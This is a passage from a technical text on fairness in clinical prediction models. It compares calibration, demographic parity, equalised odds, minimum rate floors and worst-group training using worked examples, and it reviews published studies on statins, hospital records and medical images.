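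Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that the choice depends on how the classifier is used. Equal false positive rates may matter most for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, and equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look. The book chooses calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. Calibration seems right for treatment decisions, because the argument for a single threshold depends on it.

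Calibration is still a weak guarantee. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank can deny loans to creditworthy people even if its risk scores are perfectly calibrated. The medical equivalent is a model that uses too little information, such as one that gives everyone in A the group's average risk of 11.5% and everyone in B the average of 5.7%. This model is calibrated in both groups, so an audit of calibration alone would not detect a problem. But with a 10% threshold, doctors would treat everyone in A and nobody in B, and the sNBs would fall to 8,933 in A and 9,430 in B.

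### What each criterion does to groups A and B

The following table shows what happens if a hospital changes its treatment policy to meet a criterion. All sNBs and gaps are per 10,000 people.

| Policy | Treated in A | Treated in B | sNB of A | sNB of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 10% | 600 | 1,200 | 9,128 | 9,569 | 441 |
| Demographic parity at 30% | 600 | 2,400 | 9,128 | 9,502 | 374 |
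| Demographic parity at 18% | 360 | 1,440 | 9,061 | 9,556 | 495 |
| Demographic parity at 15% | 300 | 1,200 | 9,044 | 9,569 | 525 |
| Equal false positive rates of 12% | 308 | 1,200 | 9,047 | 9,569 | 522 |
| Equalised odds, best version | 600 | 2,193 | 9,128 | 9,498 | 370 |
| Treating everyone | 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,933 | 9,191 | 258 |

**Demographic parity.** The hospital can equalise selection rates at 30% by treating another 1,200 people in B whose risk is 2%, but they lose more from treatment than they gain. B's sNB falls by 67 and A gains nothing, so this is levelling down. If the hospital instead cuts A's selection rate to 15%, it withdraws treatment from 300 people with a 20% risk. A, the worst-off group, loses 83 units, and the gap widens from 441 to 525. Keeping the total at 1,800 treated people, or 18% of each group, harms both groups.

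The same criterion can help A if the model is faulty. Suppose the model multiplies every risk in A by 0.4, so that people with a 20% risk appear to have an 8% risk. Doctors then treat only the 200 people in A with a 40% risk, and A's sNB is 9,017. Raising A's selection rate from 10% to B's 15% adds 100 people with a 20% risk and increases A's sNB to 9,044. Correcting the estimates would increase it further, to 9,128.

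Demographic parity is most useful when recorded differences in risk are not real, for example because doctors under-diagnose a disease in one group. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend it for settings where prejudice is likely and there is no agreed ground truth, such as access to education. One American algorithm used health-care costs to measure need, and Matos and colleagues suggest that a check that does not rely on outcome labels might have exposed the problem before hospitals used the algorithm. In such cases, unequal selection rates are a reason to examine the labels, but they do not show what the right rates are.

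The hospital already comes very close to meeting equal opportunity, with recall of 69.6% in A and 70.2% in B under the single threshold. A is still 441 units worse off because it has more disease, so equal recall leaves more disease untreated there. Raising A's recall to close the 0.6-point gap would mean treating about 28 people with a 5% risk, which would reduce A's benefit by about 4 units.

If the model underestimates A's risks as before, recall is 35% in A and 70% in B. The right remedy is to treat the 400 people in A with a 20% risk, which raises A to 9,128 and equalises recall, as equal opportunity requires. But the hospital can also meet that criterion by reducing B's recall to 35%, which lowers B to 9,518 and leaves A at 9,017.

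Groups C and D show how equal opportunity can favor the wrong group. With the same λ of 0.5 and threshold of 10%, C has an sNB of 9,139 and D has 9,250. C is worse off, even though its recall is 20 points higher, because doctors flag many healthy people in C to find each case. Raising D's recall to C's 75% would require treating people with a 5% risk, who make up 40% of the group. D's sNB would then fall to 9,139, closing the gap without helping anyone. Reducing C's recall to 55% instead would lower C's sNB to 9,102.

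Groups with equal recall receive roughly equal shares of their attainable gain if needless treatment does little harm compared with a missed case. The same is true when PPV is similar across groups, as in A and B, where the shares are 48% and 49%. Equal recall does not indicate similar levels of benefit unless prevalence is also similar.

**Equalised odds** requires A and B to have the same recall and the same false positive rate. The model separates ill from healthy people less well in A than in B, so at any given recall, A has the higher false positive rate. The only way to match both rates is to make decisions in B as inaccurate as those in A. The version that is best for both groups keeps A's current policy. In B, doctors leave 174 people with a 15% risk untreated and treat 1,167 people with a 2% risk. This adds 995 needless treatments and misses about three more cases, so B loses 71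 units without any gain for A.

To match only the false positive rates, the hospital can treat fewer people in A, but this lowers A's recall from 70% to 44%.

Treating everyone and treating no one both meet demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, because the selection, true positive and false positive rates are the same in both groups (100% if everyone is treated, 0% if no one is). Treating everyone also produces the smallest gap in the table, but it harms both groups.

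Writing sNB in terms of the two error rates shows when equalised odds would equalise benefit:

sNB = 1 − π + λ × [π × recall − (1 − π) × false positive rate × t*/(1 − t*)]

If two groups have the same prevalence, λ and threshold, equalised odds (equal recall and equal false positive rates) gives them the same sNB. If only their prevalences differ, the group with more disease normally remains worse off. Even when equalised odds equalises benefit, the shared level may be lower than either group could have had.

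### The statin study

Whether these losses matter in practice depends on how much the criteria distort a real model. Pfohl and colleagues tested this with American insurance records covering 5.8 million patients aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. Their models estimated the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or fatal coronary heart disease. The estimated incidence was 13.6% in Black patients, 11.0% in white patients, 10.4% in Hispanic patients and 8.3% in Asian patients. American guidelines classify risk as intermediate from 7.5% and high from 20%, and the study used both cutoffs as treatment thresholds.

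The first experiment compared pooled training with three other methods: training a separate model for each group, penalizing differences in AUC or log-loss between each group and the population, and worst-case training. Worst-case training gives more weight to the group on which the model currently performs worst.

Pooled training typically gave every group its highest AUC. The penalties and worst-case training did not improve any group's AUC and usually lowered it substantially. Some of the alternatives did improve calibration in some groups. No method consistently beat pooled training on net benefit, though separate models and worst-case training on AUC produced small gains in a few cases.

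Those gains came from better calibration. Once the researchers adjusted each model's cut-off for its miscalibration, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than pooled training did. So none did better on maximin, which aims to raise the benefit of the worst-off group.

In the paper's charts of these comparisons, the differences from pooled training stay within about 3 events per 1,000 people at the 7.5% threshold, with harms converted into the same unit. A difference of 3 would not be negligible, since giving everyone a statin would gain only about 10 per 1,000 by the same formula.

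The second experiment added a penalty for violating equalised odds and increased its strength in five steps. Without the penalty, recall and the false positive rate were both highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, in line with how common the disease was in each group. An auditor who looked only at recall would conclude that the model served Black patients best, even though the disease was most common among them.

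As the penalty grew, the error rates converged and the AUC fell in every group. The two weakest penalties did little or no harm to net benefit and slightly improved calibration, because the original model had overestimated risk. The strongest penalties clearly reduced net benefit in every group. They pushed everyone's predicted risk towards the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones.

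Most of the loss came from this miscalibration, so the researchers could recover much of it by moving the cut-offs. But this undid the equalised odds, and error rates then varied between groups about as much as they had under pooled training, or more. In this study, a hospital therefore had to choose between equal error rates and most of the benefit.

The results depend on several assumptions:

- A statin cuts everyone's risk by 27.5%. The researchers derived this figure from trial evidence and the average cholesterol level in their data, and did not estimate separate effects for each group.
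- The harm of taking a statin is the same for everyone, whatever their risk or group.
- Errors in recording heart attacks and strokes do not differ between groups.
- There is no limit on how many people doctors can treat. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that with limited places, groups can lose different amounts of benefit even under a single threshold.
- The patients with complete follow-up can stand in for the rest. For about 82% of patients, the ten-year outcome was unknown because they started a statin, died of another cause or left their insurer first. The researchers gave more weight to patients who resembled the missing ones, which works only if the recorded data explain who went missing.

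The last assumption is probably the weakest. Doctors tend to prescribe statins to people they consider high-risk, perhaps using information that isn't in insurance claims.

The size of the data set also limits how far the findings apply. The smallest group by race and sex, Asian men, had 77,098 members, so pooled training had plenty of examples from every group. The models also used race, ethnicity and sex as inputs. A hospital with a few hundred patients from a minority group, or a model without these inputs, could get different results.

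Later studies offer partial support. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found that diabetes models tailored to each ethnic group performed about as well as one model that used ethnicity as a predictor, which fits the finding that separate models add little, but they did not test worst-case training. The statin study also measures net benefit rather than sNB, so it can show whether a training method helps Black patients but not whether they end up worse off than white patients.

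### Verdicts on 63 metrics

Clinical researchers have many fairness metrics to choose from and little guidance on which to use. Of the 63 metrics that Matos and colleagues found, 48 compare some aspect of performance between groups and 15 compare predictions without using outcomes. Thirty-three depend on a threshold, which researchers often choose without a clinical reason. Only two concern fairness between individuals, and only subgroup net benefit measures clinical utility.

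The review sorts the metrics into three levels: recommended under stated conditions, use with caution, and inadvisable. These are its verdicts on the ones that matter most here:

| Metric | Verdict | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Use with caution | Suitable only if risk does not differ between groups |
| Equal opportunity | Use with caution | Report it together with false positive rates |
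| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | Unclear how to combine the two error rates |
| AUC parity | Recommended | Pair it with a comparison of calibration |
| Worst-group recall | Use with caution | Sensitive to outliers and may lead to levelling down |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | Needs a clear clinical rationale and more testing |

On equalised odds, the review accepts that recall and false positive rates can be informative side by side, but objects to merging them into one number that is hard to interpret. It also notes that equalised odds and equal PPV cannot both hold when prevalence differs. Pfohl and colleagues make the stronger objection that a good model should produce unequal error rates when incidence differs. Mittelstadt and colleagues, by contrast, give the treatment of illness as an example where equalised odds is justified. They propose raising performance where it is low,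 so they would presumably not support the changes to group B described above.

The recommendation of AUC parity should be applied with some care. The AUC is 0.74 in group A and 0.81 in group B, even though every risk estimate is correct. This difference is a good reason to look for predictors that work better in A, because they could raise A's sNB, but not to prefer a model with an AUC of 0.74 in both groups. The review itself warns that the clinical implications of a given difference in AUC can depend on the level of performance.

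Worst-group recall is the listed metric most similar to maximin, and the review links it to Rawls. The review recommends it only for describing results, and only if outliers are unlikely, because a small group can have the lowest recall by chance. Maximizing worst-group recall also means treating everyone, and group A loses 195 units as a result.

The verdicts are qualitative judgements. Matos and colleagues did not test the metrics on data, and they call for simulations and studies of real patients to test them. They searched literature published up to October 2024, so the review does not cover newer proposals such as gAUC.

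### Auditing by a fixed tolerance

Developers have often skipped fairness metrics. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked at 45 prominent articles on risk models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found none that evaluated a fairness metric. Developers who do use these metrics need to decide how large a difference between subgroups is acceptable, and they often set a tolerance in advance.

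Zhang (2026), in *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment*, compared false positive and false negative rates by sex, age and education for a model that screens older people in Nanjing, China. The model uses data from activity trackers and neighbourhood maps to predict who will score below 26 on the MoCA, a short cognitive test. Zhang set a tolerance of ten percentage points and, when differences were larger, tried other thresholds or reweighting the data.

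Differences by age and education were larger than those between men and women, which were small. Choosing a threshold for each group narrowed some of the gaps but modestly reduced accuracy. Zhang concluded that recruiting more people or reweighting would be a better long-term solution.

The groups were too small for this tolerance to be informative. The study had 421 participants, and Zhang tested the model on 126 of them. Only 25 of those had at most a primary education, and four were aged 80 or over. About two thirds of all participants had cognitive impairment, so the 25 probably included about eight people without it. One more false positive among eight people raises the false positive rate by 12.5 percentage points, which is more than the tolerance.

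The threshold is also a problem. Zhang chose the one that maximised recall minus the false positive rate, without considering how much harm each type of error does. For calibrated risks, this is equivalent to setting t* to the prevalence, here about 67.5%. A threshold that high makes sense only if a needless cognitive assessment does about twice as much harm as a needed one does good. Matching error rates at this threshold is therefore not very informative about which group benefits least from the screening.

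Even with unlimited data, an audit's result can depend on which rate the auditor checks and whether the limit is a difference or a ratio. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* compares false negative rates and counts a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.25 as a violation. Groups A and B would pass that test with a ratio of 1.02 but fail Zhang's, because their false positive rates differ by 13 points. False negative rates of 2% and 3% would satisfy a ten-point tolerance but fail the ratio test, because their ratio is 1.5.

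A tolerance on calibration is more useful, because correcting a violation usually helps the group concerned. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths among intensive care patients, flagged any group with an AUC more than 0.03 below the overall figure or a calibration gap above 0.02. Among 9,806 test patients, it flagged five groups, including patients aged 80 or over, who had an AUC of 0.853 against 0.897 overall. The calibration gap was 0.024 in the 895 Black patients and 0.030, in the opposite direction, in the 1,826 patients of other or unknown race. The study recommends recalibrating the model for these two groups before any hospital uses it. The benefit to patients depends on how many have risks close enough to the treatment threshold for the correction to change their care.

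## Adjusting and training a model to raise the worst-off group

Recalibration corrects a group's risk estimates. To do more for a group, developers can keep the finished model and give each group its own cut-off, or they can train a new model that puts more weight on the group it serves worst. Changing the cut-offs takes much less work, since it requires only the existing risk estimates and each patient's group.

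### Why parity moves both groups

Suppose a well-calibrated model flags everyone whose risk is above 50%, which produces the fewest errors if a missed case and a needless flag count equally. It flags 300 of the 1,000 people in group 1 and 200 of the 1,000 in group 2. Near the cut-off, each group has 20 people per percentage point of risk.

To equalize selection rates, the hospital could flag another 100 people in group 2 by lowering that group's cut-off to 45%. Flagging someone with a 49% risk is wrong 51% of the time, compared with 49% for not flagging them, so flagging adds 0.02 expected errors. For someone with a 45% risk, it adds 0.10. The average over the 100 people is 0.05, or 5 extra errors in total.

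Flagging 50 more people in group 2 and 50 fewer in group 1 achieves parity with fewer errors. The cut-offs become 47.5% in group 2 and 52.5% in group 1, and each group has 1.25 extra errors, for a total of 2.5. The first few changes in either group add almost no errors, so the most accurate way to reach parity is to change some flags in both. However, removing flags from 50 people in group 1 does not help group 2.

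*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* proved that this strategy is optimal for calibrated scores. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that it is optimal much more widely, because every group contains some people whose data are uninformative and whose labels a developer can change with little loss of accuracy. Replacing accuracy with net benefit doesn't avoid the problem either, because the loss from treating someone below the treatment threshold grows with their distance from it. Small changes in both groups therefore still lose less net benefit than a large change in one.

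Parity criteria allow this because they do not specify the shared rate, and developers normally pick the one with the highest accuracy.

Mittelstadt and colleagues looked for this pattern in two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. For Fairlearn, they ran the example from the quick-start guide, which fits decision trees to a standard income dataset. They required men and women to have equal selection rates, then equal true positive rates, then equal true negative rates. They let the trees grow to a depth of 10 instead of 4, so that the models could treat men and women differently. Each time, the rate rose for the group that had started lower and fell for the other. Selection and true positive rates fell for men, and the true negative rate fell for women.

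AI Fairness 360 collects research code by many authors, and some of its examples failed to improve fairness even on their own training data. One example that did improve fairness reweights the data before training, and it too raised the rate for women and lowered it for men.

These experiments show that the losses are easy to miss, because fairness reports usually give only the size of the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't establish whether the losses were avoidable.

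### Minimum rate constraints

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the demand for equality with a minimum rate constraint, a floor that every group must reach. The method works on a finished model:

1. Choose a rate that harms people when it is too low, such as recall.
2. Add a separate offset to each group's scores, which has the same effect as moving that group's cut-off.
3. Try many combinations of offsets, and record the overall accuracy and the lowest group rate for each.
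4. Discard every combination that is worse on both counts than some other combination. The rest form a Pareto front.
5. Decide how high the floor should be, and use the most accurate combination that reaches it.

Lowering the better-off group's rate can't help to meet a floor, so the search has no reason to do it. In the example above, a floor of 25% on selection rates gives group 2 everything that the most accurate version of parity gave it, with half the extra errors:

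| | Flagged in group 1 | Flagged in group 2 | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Parity with the fewest errors | 250 | 250 | 2.5 |
| Floor of 25% | 300 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Floor of 30%, which also gives parity | 300 | 300 | 5 |

Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same ordering in the income data. When they enforced ordinary demographic parity, the selection rate for men kept falling as the gap narrowed. When they instead set a minimum selection rate and raised it, the rate for women rose until it reached the men's rate, and then both rose together. Raising women's rate to match men's while leaving men's unchanged reduced overall accuracy more than ordinary parity did. Raising women's rate only to the level they had under ordinary parity reduced it less. Of these three approaches, only ordinary parity reduced accuracy for men. Very high minimum rates reduced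 accuracy substantially because more than three quarters of the people in the data had a negative label. The demonstration used training data, so it doesn't show how well a minimum rate holds for new people.

A floor on recall can still harm patients if it is set without regard to the treatment threshold. Groups A and B, from the example of the 800 treatment places, both have a recall of about 70% when places are unlimited and doctors treat everyone above a 10% risk. To meet a floor of 80%, the hospital would have to treat 480 more people in A, all with a 5% risk, and 2,240 more in B, all with a 2% risk. Both groups would be worse off, even though the hospital had not levelled either down to close a gap. A's sNB would fall from 9,128 to 9,061 per 10,000 and B's from 9,569 to 9,444.

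A recall floor is useful when the model underestimates a group's risk, because the extra people it brings into treatment then have a true risk above the treatment threshold. It would be safer to set the floor on sNB itself, or at least to check that sNB rises with recall.

### Image classifiers that got worse for everyone

Changing the cut-offs usually improves the chosen rate for at least one group, but changing how a large neural network is trained doesn't guarantee even that. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of published fairness methods on models that predicted labels, such as whether a person wears glasses, from photographs of celebrities. Sex was the protected attribute. The methods included oversampling the smaller group, adding a fairness penalty to the loss and training the network to ignore sex.

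Every existing method lowered accuracy for both groups, but more for the group that had started higher, so the gaps shrank and the standard fairness measures improved. All but one of the methods also reduced the true positive rate, although equal opportunity is defined in terms of that rate.

Zietlow and colleagues explain this by splitting a group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction, bias is the error that arises because the model can't fit the pattern, and variance is the extra error that comes from having learned from one limited sample. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which removes the bias, and each image in these datasets has a single fixed label, which removes the noise. The gap between groups A and B is then roughly

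gap ≈ |variance in A − variance in B|

This gap does not appear in the training data, where the model makes almost no errors on either group, so a penalty on unequal training errors has nothing to correct and may only disrupt learning. Making the model worse still narrows the gap on new images, because a model that guesses at random performs equally badly for everyone.

The argument applies less directly to a logistic regression on hospital records, where training errors stay large and patients with the same recorded data often have different outcomes. Developers should still measure each group's performance on patients who were not in the training data, and report the worst-off group's performance as well as the gap between groups.

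### Giving the worst-off group more weight

In pooled training, a group with a tenth of the patients has about a tenth of the influence on the model. Worst-group training increases that influence for as long as the group does badly. Let Lₖ be the average loss in group k, qₖ the group's weight and η (eta) a positive number that sets the size of the steps. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Fit the model by minimising the weighted loss q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + …
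2. Calculate each group's loss under this model.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × Lₖ).
4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

Large neural networks take too long to refit from scratch each time, so in practice the algorithm updates the weights after each small batch of patients and then adjusts the model slightly.

A model with no predictors, which gives everyone the same risk, shows how this works. In group 1, which has 90% of the patients, 10% fall ill, and in group 2, which has the rest, 30% fall ill. The shared risk that minimises the weighted log-loss is the weighted average of the two prevalences. The weights start at 0.9 and 0.1, so the first model gives everyone a risk of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. Log-loss is then 0.327 in group 1 and 0.726 in group 2.

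With η = 2, group 1's weight becomes 0.9 × exp(0.654) = 1.731 and group 2's becomes 0.1 × exp(1.451) = 0.427. Dividing by their sum gives 0.80 and 0.20. The refitted model gives everyone a risk of 14.0%, and another round raises this to 16.8%:

| | Weight of group 1 | Weight of group 2 | Shared risk | Loss in group 1 | Loss in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 | 12.0% | 0.327 | 0.726 |
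| After one round | 0.80 | 0.20 | 14.0% | 0.332 | 0.696 |
| After two rounds | 0.66 | 0.34 | 16.8% | 0.344 | 0.664 |
| After very many rounds | 0 | 1 | 30.0% | 0.441 | 0.611 |

If the treatment threshold is 15%, two rounds are enough to move from treating nobody to treating everybody. This helps group 2, whose true risk is 30%, and harms group 1, whose true risk is 10%.

### The group with the highest loss may just have more illness

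The last row of the table shows a serious problem with this algorithm. Group 2 ends up with all the weight and group 1 gets a risk estimate three times too high, yet group 2 still has the higher loss. Group 2's estimate is exactly right, but log-loss also depends on prevalence, so the group's loss can't fall below 0.611 in this model.

One remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the loss it would have if the model gave everyone in the group the group's average risk. This baseline loss is 0.325 for group 1 and 0.611 for group 2. The remainder is the part of the loss that a better estimate could remove. Minimising the larger remainder gives a shared risk of about 19%, where both remainders are 0.033. This is a compromise between the groups, whereas minimising the larger raw loss gives 30%.

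Real hospital data have the same problem. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Stanford hospital records to predict which patients would die in hospital. With few exceptions, groups with higher death rates had higher losses, and the losses were essentially unrelated to how well the model ranked patients or how well calibrated it was. Death rates ranged from 0.6% among patients aged 30 to 44 to 4.1% among those aged 75 to 89.

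Patients aged 18 to 29 and those aged 75 to 89 tied for the lowest AUC, at 0.73. Among racial and ethnic groups, white patients had the lowest AUC (0.80), calibration was notably poor for Black patients, and the death rate was highest in a mixed category called "Other". An algorithm that prioritises groups by raw loss would tend to favour the "Other" group, whether or not the model performed poorly for it.

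### Training as a game

Diana and colleagues describe worst-group training as a game between two players, a learner that fits the model and a regulator that sets the group weights. In each round, the regulator raises the weights of groups with high errors, and the learner finds the best model for the new weights. The result is a mixture that picks one of the fitted models at random for each prediction.

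They prove that, with K groups and errors between 0 and 1, the largest group error of this mixture is within ε of the smallest possible after

T = ln(K) / (2ε²) rounds

For four groups, that is 277 rounds with an ε of 0.05 and 6,931 with an ε of 0.01. The proof assumes that the learner can find the best model for any set of weights, which is true for linear regression but not for minimising the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions. For those decisions, developers minimise log-loss instead and lose the guarantee about the errors.

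A hospital would probably not want to assign models to patients at random. With log-loss, it can average the models' risk estimates instead, because a group's loss under the averaged estimate is never higher than its average loss under the separate models.

Diana and colleagues compared this method with one that enforces equal errors across groups, using COMPAS data on criminal defendants grouped by race and by sex. Group errors ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5% with minimax, and from 38% to 39% with equal errors. The earlier dominance proof guarantees that a true minimax model is at least as good for every group as an equal-error model. Here the equal-error model was worse for every group by at least five percentage points, though these errors were measured on the training data.

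Their second algorithm is for the version of the goal that caps each group's error. A group's extra weight rises while its error is above the cap and falls back towards zero once it is below. Allowing each group some error is useful because removing the last of it can raise the overall error. When they capped false positive rates in the COMPAS data at 5%, the overall error was 39%, and lowering the cap to zero raised it to 44%.

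Extending the game to leximin requires a different set of caps. Standard optimisation methods don't easily handle a cap on the second-largest error, because which group is second changes from model to model. Diana and colleagues instead cap the error of every single group, then the sum of errors for every pair, then for every set of three, and so on. Five groups require 31 caps, and the number roughly doubles with each extra group. The algorithm doesn't have to check them all because, for example, the sum for any set of three groups can't exceed the sum of the three largest errors.

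### When reweighting can help

Two models can have the same worst-group loss even though one is worse for every other group. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, exclude the worse model by considering only models on the Pareto front, where no group's loss can fall unless another's rises. Any model that minimises a weighted sum of the group losses, with every weight above zero, is on this front, so their algorithm searches for weights. It shifts weight towards the groups whose loss is at or above the lowest worst-group loss found so far, refits, and keeps the new model if its worst-group loss is lower.

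Martinez and colleagues also derive the best model for a given set of weights, assuming unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. For each patient, this model estimates a weighted average of the groups' risks for patients with the same predictors. A group's loss is the lowest that any model could achieve for it, plus a penalty for the distance between this average and the group's own risk.

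This penalty vanishes if patients with the same predictors have the same risk whatever their group, or if the predictors identify each patient's group, so the model can give each group its own estimate. In both cases a single model is best for every group, and changing the weights achieves nothing. The example with the shared risk is the opposite extreme, because a model without predictors can't tell the groups apart.

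On a real medical task, Martinez and colleagues appear to get a spectacular result. They predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' notes:

| | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Largest difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Equal numbers from each group | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax Pareto training | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
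| The same, then adjusted towards equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

But the eight groups were combinations of age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. For patients who died, accuracy is the same as recall, so the 19% presumably means the pooled model missed most deaths in one group at its default cut-off. A lower cut-off would have caught many of them without retraining. The result shows that the method can rebalance missed deaths against false alarms, but not that it can make a model work better for an ethnic group. In the last row, the adjustment lowered overall accuracy by 3.8 points and did not help the worst-off group.

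In an income-prediction task where the groups were just men and women, the gain was tiny. With logistic regression, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.0% for men, the worse-served group, and fell from 92.3% to 91.9% for women. Both changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

### Tests on hospital records

Pfohl and colleagues ran the largest comparison on medical records, with mostly negative results. It covered five prediction tasks in three American databases. Three tasks used Stanford records of 212,140 patients to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. The other two tasks were to predict death in intensive care, one using 21,139 patients in the MIMIC-III database and the other using 30,680 in eICU.

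For each task, the researchers compared pooled training with these alternatives:

- a separate model for each group
- training batches with equal numbers from each group
- choosing the model's settings by its results in the worst-off group instead of by the average
- five versions of worst-group training, which differed in how they identified the worst-off group. One used the raw loss, one subtracted the loss due to prevalence, two adjusted for group size and one used AUC.

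The researchers defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, and tested every model on the quarter of patients they had kept out of training. In most cases, pooled training performed best overall, for the worst-off group, and for each group separately. No alternative improved the readmission model, and pooled training also performed best on both intensive care databases.

Most of the exceptions that Pfohl and colleagues describe in detail concern deaths at Stanford. Calibration error here is the average distance between predicted and observed risk, in percentage points.

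| Alternative to pooled training | Main improvements for particular groups |
|---|---|
| Separate models | Calibration error 0.30 points lower at ages 18 to 29 and 0.27 lower at 30 to 44 |
| Equal numbers in each batch | Calibration error 0.35 points lower in Black patients |
| Settings chosen by worst-group AUC | AUC 0.007 higher in women and 0.013 higher in the "Other" category |
| Worst-group training | Calibration error 0.37 points lower at ages 75 to 89 |

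Some of these improvements may be flukes. With 13 groups and three performance measures, each method had 39 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one apparent improvement. The improvement for Black patients is the most interesting because it roughly halves a calibration error that was 0.65 points under pooled training.

Choosing settings by worst-group AUC worsened the model's overall calibration. Worst-group training by age reduced AUC and worsened calibration, particularly for younger patients. The version that used AUC to find the worst-off group did the most harm, and the one that subtracted the loss due to prevalence did the least. The simpler alternatives typically performed better than worst-group training and need less computing.

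Martinez and colleagues' analysis of reweighting suggests why so little worked. The Stanford models took age, sex, race and ethnicity as inputs and were flexible enough to learn a different pattern for each group, so reweighting had little conflict between groups to resolve. The statin study also gave its models these inputs and found similar results.

The comparison doesn't settle the matter. It used large datasets and mostly flexible models, and Pfohl and colleagues say that worst-group methods might do better with simpler models, smaller datasets or extremely small groups. The test also had limited power to detect modest gains. Stanford had 8,189 Black patients, of whom about 163 died, so the test set contained only about 41 of those deaths. The AUC for Black patients was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.87. The study also didn't measure net benefit, so it can't show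 directly how the methods would affect a group's sNB.

Still, a developer with a large dataset and a flexible model should start with pooled training, then try separate models or equal sampling before anything more elaborate.

### Tests on medical images

*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model can have similar AUCs across groups but make different errors in each. In earlier chest X-ray studies, the AUCs for Black and white patients were often comparable, but at a single cut-off the models missed more disease in Black patients and raised more false alarms in white patients.

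Their method adds a penalty during training. In each batch of images, it finds the group whose ill members have the lowest average predicted risk, and the group whose healthy members have the highest. The penalty grows when the lowest-scoring ill patients in the first group rank below healthy patients from any group, or when the highest-scoring healthy patients in the second group rank above ill patients from any group. Groups can be defined by age, sex and race at the same time.

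Like raw loss, this way of finding the worst-off group can single out a group whose risk estimates are all correct. In the example of groups A and B, A has the lower average predicted risk among people who fall ill and the higher average among those who stay healthy. The penalty would therefore treat A as both underdiagnosed and overdiagnosed, although the actual problem is that its illness is harder to predict.

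Kurian and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 eye scans, to detect glaucoma, and on 82,282 chest X-rays, to detect three common conditions. They compared it with ordinary training and five established fairness methods, one of which was worst-group training. The disparity score below is 0 if all groups have the same true and false positive rates:

| | Disparity, eye scans | Change in AUC | Disparity, chest X-rays | Change in AUC |
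|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| Worst-group training | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| New penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

This does not contradict the hospital-records comparison, where methods aimed at the worst-off group clearly had an effect, because the disparity score measures only relative gaps. It divides the lowest group's true positive rate by the highest group's, does the same for false positive rates, and subtracts the average of the two ratios from 1. If the true positive rates are 60% and 80% and the false positive rates are 10% and 20%, the score is 0.375. If the 80% falls to 65% and the 10% rises to 20%, the score drops to 0.04, an improvement of about 90%, even though no group has gained anything.

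Kurian and colleagues say that their method does not help one group at another's expense, but their published results include only these ratios and the overall AUC, not the rates for each group. Readers therefore cannot tell whether true positive rates rose in the groups where they were lowest or fell in the others. All six fairness methods reduced the overall AUC on both datasets, which is compatible with the finding that pooled training is hard to beat. The study is good evidence that a penalty can narrow gaps in error rates with a small loss of AUC, but it neither confirms nor overturns the earlier results on whether the worst-off group does better.

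Martinez and colleagues also studied more than 10,000 medical images of skin lesions. They found no significant difference by age or race with ordinary training, so they used the seven diagnoses as groups. For the worst-predicted diagnosis, the Brier score, a measure of squared error, fell from 1.38 to 0.56, while the average over all images rose from 0.31 to 0.49. As with the intensive care deaths, this is a trade between outcomes. The trade might be valuable if the neglected diagnosis is dangerous, but the result is not evidence about protected groups.

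### More or better data

If training methods can't do much more for a group with the existing data, Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting data from more patients in the group or recording additional information that makes the group's outcomes easier to predict. Hospitals with few such patients could combine their data, for example by training a shared model without moving the records. Pfohl and colleagues did not measure how much these steps would help.

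Zietlow and colleagues do have a measurement, though for artificial images. Their method regularly checks which group has the lowest accuracy on held-out photographs. It then takes a photograph from that group, finds similar ones with the same label, and uses an image generator to blend them into a new example. They tested it with groups defined by sex alone and with groups defined by sex and the label being predicted:

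| Groups | Real training images | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Overall accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10,000 | 85.68% | 85.93% | 89.41% | 89.57% |
| Sex and label | 10,000 | 62.16% | 64.36% | 85.65% | 84.91% |
| Sex and label | 160,000 | 61.74% | 68.06% | 87.37% | 85.77% |

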